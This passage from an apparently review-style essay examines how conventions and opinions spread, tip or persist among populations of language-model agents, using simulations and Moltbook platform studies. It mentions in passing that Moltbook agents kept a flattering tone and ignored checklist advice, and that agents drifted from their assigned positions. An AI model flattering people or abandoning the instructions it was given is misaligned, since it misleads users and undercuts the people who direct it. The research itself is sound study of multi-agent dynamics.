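| Network | Best-connected agents | Random agents | Least-connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hubs | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
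| Almost no hubs | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

These differences almost disappear if we count links instead of agents. In the network with hubs, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they hold about 16% of all link ends. The least-connected 35% hold about 17%. In the network with almost no hubs, all three medians correspond to about 13% of link ends. If every link is equally likely to be used, then whether the convention changes in a typical case depends on the share of interactions that involve a fixed agent. This is a calculation from the medians, and individual cases vary widely. The mean critical mass for hubs was 9.0%, more than three times the median, and in seven cases with fixed agents in the least-connected positions, the convention changed only when every agent was fixed.

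De Marzo and colleagues also point out that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a small group that posts more often than others can have as much influence as a larger one.

Fixed agents that move between neighbourhoods may not need a critical mass. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated rule-based agents on grids and on networks with a few long-range links. Each free agent adopted the behaviour most common among its neighbours over recent steps, while fixed agents sometimes swapped places with a neighbouring free agent. In many settings, the fixed agents' behaviour eventually took over completely, and their mobility had the largest effect on how quickly this happened. Fixed agents that happen to gather around a free agent form a local majority, and the agents they convert can support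 one another after the fixed agents move on. Free agents never depart from the rule at random, so a fully converted population never reverts.

### Fixed beliefs that block agreement

When agents express beliefs as percentages, fixed agents may prevent agreement without changing others' beliefs much. In Dhayalkar's simulations of 10,000 agents, which were based on measured model responses, up to 10% of the agents were fixed and always gave the claim a 95% chance of being true. After 30 rounds, they had moved the population's average belief by at most 15 percentage points.

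That is far less than we would expect from either copying or averaging. Under the voter rule, a group with 10% fixed agents would see about 95% of its free agents converted in 30 rounds. If agents instead moved halfway towards each peer's estimate, the free agents' average would close about 79% of its distance to the fixed agents' position. The models' own drift therefore seems to outweigh the fixed agents' influence.

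Yet the share of runs that reached consensus fell sharply in most models:

| Model | Consensus with no fixed agents | With 10% fixed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |

Part of this fall may come from how Dhayalkar measured consensus. A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of beliefs was below 12 percentage points, and the paper does not specify whether this includes the fixed agents. If it does, a population in which every free agent holds a belief of 50% would fail the test, because the fixed agents alone would raise the standard deviation to 13.5 points. This cannot explain the whole result for Llama, because its populations ended with high belief in the true claim, close to the fixed agents' position, but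 none of its runs with 10% fixed agents reached consensus. At least in those runs, the free agents probably disagreed with one another.

Disagreement of this kind does not show that a minority behaviour survived, because a population can fail to agree when its beliefs are widely spread and no lasting group shares the fixed agents' view. In Qwen2.5 3B, the number of runs with two large opposing camps did not increase.

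### Does the minority behaviour last?

Most of these experiments measure whether fixed agents take over, so they provide little evidence about whether a minority behaviour survives when a takeover fails. Passaro and colleagues counted how often the convention flipped, but not how many free agents used the minority word in runs where it didn't. Ashery and colleagues report that populations with fewer fixed agents than the critical mass settled into a mixed state, but they attribute this to the fixed agents' continued use of their own word. A population with 10% fixed agents would be mixed in this sense even if no free agent ever copied them.

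De Marzo and colleagues come closest to measuring whether a minority view survives. They varied the number of fixed agents and recorded the average opinion of the free agents separately, including when there were too few fixed agents to cause a flip. These records show how many free agents held the minority view at each level. But the researchers used them to locate the flips and did not test how long the minority view would last, and the short measurement periods would make that hard to judge.

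No known experiment places fixed agents for each of the two behaviours in a language-model population, the arrangement that keeps both behaviours alive among agents that only copy. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011) studies competing committed groups in the naming game, but not with language models.

The response curve gives a clear prediction for such an experiment. If a share q of the population is fixed on each side, the two groups cancel out in what free agents see, and

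m = tanh(β(1 − 2q)m).

At β = 2 and with 5% of agents fixed on each side, about 97% of the free agents still follow one behaviour and about 3% follow the other. The minority is about the same size as when 5% of agents are fixed on its side alone, because the fixed agents on the majority side replace free agents who would nearly all have agreed with them. The majority disappears only when at least 25% of agents are fixed on each side. Pure copiers with 5% fixed on each side would split about evenly on average, so a few hundred agents would be enough to tell the two rules apart.

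## Where do deployed agent systems depart from these models?

The calculations so far assume that agents start out independent, change one at a time, pass on nothing but their choices and belong to a population of constant size. Deployed systems break all four assumptions. A shared model, instruction file or coordinator makes agents agree sooner than the voter rule predicts, but growth, restarts and inexact copying can keep behaviours varied for longer.

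### Agreement before any interaction

Agents that run on the same model can agree before they exchange any messages. In a pilot for *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) let agents with different personas write their own opening opinions on a claim. The agents all hedged, and every opinion scored exactly neutral. An experiment that started from these opinions would have recorded consensus at round zero, without any imitation.

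Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

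Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Among answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains. However, nobody collected human answers to the same prompts as a baseline.

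Counting how often answers share an idea is clearer than comparing similarity scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two of these drawn at random would both use it about 72% of the time (0.851²). Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so these figures are close to a worst case.

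To find out whether imitation adds anything, a researcher needs isolated agents with the same prompts, and several separate populations in which agents interact. With three labels, the expected match rates are roughly:

| Cause of agreement | Two isolated agents | Two agents in the same population | Two agents in different populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shared habit, no imitation | 72% | 72% | 72% |
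| Imitation, no preference | 33% | near 100% | 33% |
| Imitation, slight shared preference, large populations | just above 33% | near 100% | near 100% |

This test needs isolated agents. Without them, the last case looks like a shared habit, because interaction can amplify a slight preference until every population picks the same label.

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents argue about 12 topics for five rounds. They then fitted a statistical model that divided each change of opinion into a pull towards the partner and a pull towards a default position. In most of the six language models they tested, the pull towards the default was stronger, and the default largely matched the language model's answer when prompted alone. Two agents whose opinions end up close together may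 therefore have reached them independently.

Shared habits also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option test, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

### One edit that reaches every agent

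Under the voter rule, a new behaviour spreads one copy at a time, but a new model version or an edited instruction file can change every agent at once. The practically endless waits calculated for large majority-following groups therefore last only until the next update. An update can also eliminate a minority behaviour that fixed-policy agents were keeping alive. Ten fixed-policy agents on one model count as ten in the formulas, but one change to that model may alter them all.

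Agents on Moltbook fetch an instruction file from the platform at regular intervals, every 30 minutes since early February 2026, and carry out the steps in it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived versions of the platform's instructions with 40 days of activity. After a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because total activity dropped too. After a later redesign that discouraged posting for its own sake, daily posts on the platform fell by 48%.

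These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, so other changes may account for part of the effect. Agents also ignored advice to upvote good posts when it wasn't on their checklist. After upvoting became a checklist step, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The agents' uniform vocabulary and flattering tone persisted through all six changes studied, which suggests these habits came from the underlying models.

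A shared file or memory matters even if agents rarely consult it. Suppose 1,000 agents adopt the behaviour in a shared file in 10% of their updates and otherwise copy one another. By the earlier formula for random switching, the file has the same effect as 111 fixed agents that all hold its behaviour, and it would convert the whole population in about 52 rounds. Its influence grows with the number of readers, so in a population of a million it would be equivalent to about 111,000 fixed agents.

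Coordinators have a similar effect even if they are free agents. Suppose workers copy a coordinator in half of their updates and a random worker in the other half, while the coordinator copies one random worker per round. If we trace two workers' behaviours back through the agents they were copied from, they reach a common source after five rounds on average, however many workers there are. In a fully connected population of 1,000 without a coordinator, reaching a common source takes about 500 rounds. With the coordinator, consensus time grows only about as log N, so population size does little to predict it.

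The links in a network may not be enough to show which agents act as coordinators. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026) point out in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that agents take in only part of what they receive. If most agents attend to the same few messages, the population draws on fewer independent sources than its network links would imply, and herding can look like well-informed agreement.

### Reasons and feedback

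An agent in a voter model copies a choice regardless of the argument for it, but language-model agents usually exchange reasons too. In Nasim and Fay's main experiment, two campaign agents with equal budgets argued for and against eight claims. After the researchers subtracted the drift seen in runs without campaigns, opinions moved more in line with the evidence for each claim than with a campaigner's assigned side. Reasons can therefore bias the outcome, making the winner more predictable and weakening a minority with poor arguments.

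Task feedback has the same effect if one behaviour works better. A coding agent whose tests fail after it changes a file format has a reason to change back, whatever its peers do. If both formats pass the tests, which one the agents settle on can still depend on chance.

Ratings may affect how much agents post more than what they post. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook agents moved towards the style and subjects of their own best-rated posts. The shift they measured was no larger than the one they got after shuffling the ratings at random. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents, found that agents posted more after getting many upvotes.

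Agents on an open platform may not engage with each other's reasons. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to compare Moltbook comments with the posts they answered, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases.

### Populations that grow, restart and forget

Growth slows drift and can stop it from ever reaching consensus. Under the voter rule, the chance that two random agents use different behaviours shrinks by a fraction of about 2/N per round. Suppose a population of 1,000 doubles every 100 rounds and each newcomer copies a random member. The reductions then add up to an exponent of

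2/(1,000 × 0.00693) ≈ 0.29,

where 0.00693 is the growth rate per round. Since e^(−0.29) is about 0.75, three quarters of the initial disagreement remains however long the population keeps growing.

Real platforms gain new agents while existing ones go silent. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks of its launch in January 2026. But of the 53,809 agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues observed acting at least five times, 92.7% were silent during the last two days of the study. The number of registered accounts is therefore a poor value for the network size N.

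Restarts can also undo imitation. Minegishi and colleagues approximate an agent's state by the mix of labels in its memory, so a restart that clears this memory returns the agent to its model's default. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggests that agents influence each other only through the current prompt, without a lasting internal state. It is unclear how much Moltbook agents remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no persistent memory between sessions, while Li and colleagues list agent-level memory among the platform's features.

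Restarts can keep a minority behaviour alive, but only if agents sometimes restart with that behaviour. Suppose 1% of updates among 1,000 agents are restarts, after which an agent chooses tabs 90% of the time and spaces 10%. This has about the same effect as having nine agents that always use tabs and one that always uses spaces. On average, 10% of the population then uses spaces, and spaces are absent about 1% of the time. If restarted agents always choose tabs, spaces eventually die out.

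### What keeps an agent fixed?

In practice, a "fixed" policy can mean several things:

| How someone fixes the agent | Can peers still change its output? | What can end the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program that reads no peer messages | no | someone edits or stops the program |
| Frozen model version | yes | new messages in its context |
| Instruction repeated in every prompt | sometimes | strong contrary messages, often only for a while |
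| Instruction given once | yes | later messages outweigh it, or it drops out of the context |

Freezing a model's version fixes its weights but not its choices, as the naming games showed.

Instructions do not reliably hold an agent to an opinion or persona. Nasim and Fay checked which side each campaign message argued and found that agents did not always defend their assigned position, particularly when it conflicted with established evidence. Brockers and colleagues saw some agents depart from their assigned opinions even before the discussion started. *MoltNet* reports that agents adhered only weakly to their stated personas, and that this adherence gradually weakened further as they interacted.

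Fine-tuning can strengthen a policy, and reminders may too. When Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on messages expressing a particular opinion about climate change, its default position shifted towards that opinion. In one version of an experiment by He and colleagues, agents were told they could take their initial beliefs into account, and most of the discussions then fitted a theory in which opinions stay anchored to those beliefs.

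Whether a minority behaviour survives depends on what policy agents do after they lapse. Suppose a system has 1,000 free agents and ten policy agents on each side. If each policy agent permanently abandons its policy after an average of 500 rounds and then copies like everyone else, the last of the 20 does so after about 1,800 rounds on average. Pure copying then takes at most another 707 rounds on average to reach consensus, so these policy agents only delay it.

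If the same agents instead copy a peer in 10% of their updates and return to their policy in the other 90%, each counts as roughly 0.9 of a fixed agent, so the population never settles. An agent that often lapses but always returns to its policy can therefore protect a minority behaviour better than one that keeps to its policy for a long time and then abandons it permanently.

Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, studied agents whose commitment has a strength w and can be lost. The classical fixed agent has infinite w. According to the review *Network resilience* (2020), when meetings with opponents wear commitment down, a larger w reduces the share of committed agents needed to win over the population. If w varies widely between agents, the required share rises.

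### Uniform agents among people

A group that includes many similar AI agents does not necessarily agree more. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, participants worked in random pairs, then saw their partner's description and a similarity score. Consensus strength was the average similarity between all participants' final descriptions:

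| Share of AI agents | Consensus strength |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

The agents all ran on one model and gave similar descriptions from the start. With three agents in the group, people largely set the convention. When agents made up a larger share of the group, people moved towards the agents' language more than the reverse, but at 33.3% and 50% their descriptions still differed too much for strong agreement. At 75%, the group converged on the agents' kind of description, which listed triangles and squares where people had seen a sitting rabbit.

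Prompting the agents to persist with their own descriptions lowered consensus by a further 9.6% when their share was 33.3%, and increased their influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. A weaker model that varied its wording more had the opposite effect, raising consensus strength to 0.725. The agents' consistency therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

The exact shape of this pattern is uncertain. The 12.5% share was only three agents in one group of 24, and the test statistics for the other mixed conditions also fit a single group each. Independent groups can converge to different degrees by chance, so the dip at intermediate shares would need to be repeated with many groups.

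### Mixing models and rewriting sources

Using several models can reduce the uniformity that comes from a shared one. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested this in the AI Council, a system in which three agents debate three policy options and seven others, each with an assigned set of values, rank them. Across 120 deliberations on two topics, Sela compared versions with a single model and versions with seven different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Mixing models reduced an index of how strongly first choices concentrated on one option from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare, and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. (The index is not the plain share of the most popular option, which cannot fall below a third when there are three.)

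The seven evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so the reduction does not show that mixed models imitate less. They all read the same debate, however, which could have persuaded them in a common direction. Sela also gave each role to the model that best matched the role's values in earlier tests, which may explain some of the reduction. When an earlier design showed evaluators their peers' critiques, many switched to whichever option had not been criticised. Sela notes that mixing models did not reduce convergence in earlier work on questions with correct answers.

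Imitation can increase variety if the imitator changes what it copies. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, simulated this with 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles on each topic with AI rewrites of other articles on that topic, then measured the average similarity of the coverage.

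Instructing a model to rewrite a single source made coverage more varied in one setting and less varied in another. The original coverage was fairly uniform, with a similarity of 0.838, partly because outlets used the same news agency. When DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote a single source for each of half the articles, similarity fell to 0.809. Replacing the same articles with exact copies of their sources, which is much closer to the voter rule, raised it to 0.856. The researchers then removed articles based on agency reports, which left more varied coverage with a similarity of 0.762. In that setting, single-source rewriting raised similarity by between 0.019 and 0.044.

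About half of the increase in variety came from an explicit instruction to make each article different. The increase also partly faded when agents imitated earlier AI articles. After three rounds of replacing half the articles, similarity rose from 0.809 to 0.821, still below the original level. More varied wording also did not mean richer news. In a direct comparison, DeepSeek left out 25.4% of the names in agency articles, while journalists who adapted the same articles left out 11.8%.

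### Convergence on Moltbook

Early measurements from Moltbook show little sign that agents become more alike by interacting. Li and colleagues found that the average content of a day's posts settled quickly, while individual posts remained dissimilar. A steady average alone is weak evidence that agents influence one another, because the average of thousands of posts can be stable even if they ignore one another. A more direct test compared 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on, and a comparison with random posts from the same day gave much the same result. The most influential agents also changed from day to day, so the platform had no lasting hubs.

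This is good evidence against lasting imitation of whole posts, but the absence of platform-wide consensus is much weaker evidence against voter-like copying. If 120,000 active agents each copied a random peer every 30 minutes, forty days of copying (1,920 rounds) would remove only about 3% of the initial disagreement. Consensus from an even split would take almost five years.

*MoltNet* did find convergence in a narrower sense, with agents adopting the interaction norms of particular communities and objecting when others broke them. This need not conflict with Li and colleagues' result, because two posts on different subjects can follow the same convention and still have a low overall similarity. Shared instructions could also produce some of these norms, and separating their effect from imitation would require a comparison with isolated agents that have the same models and files.
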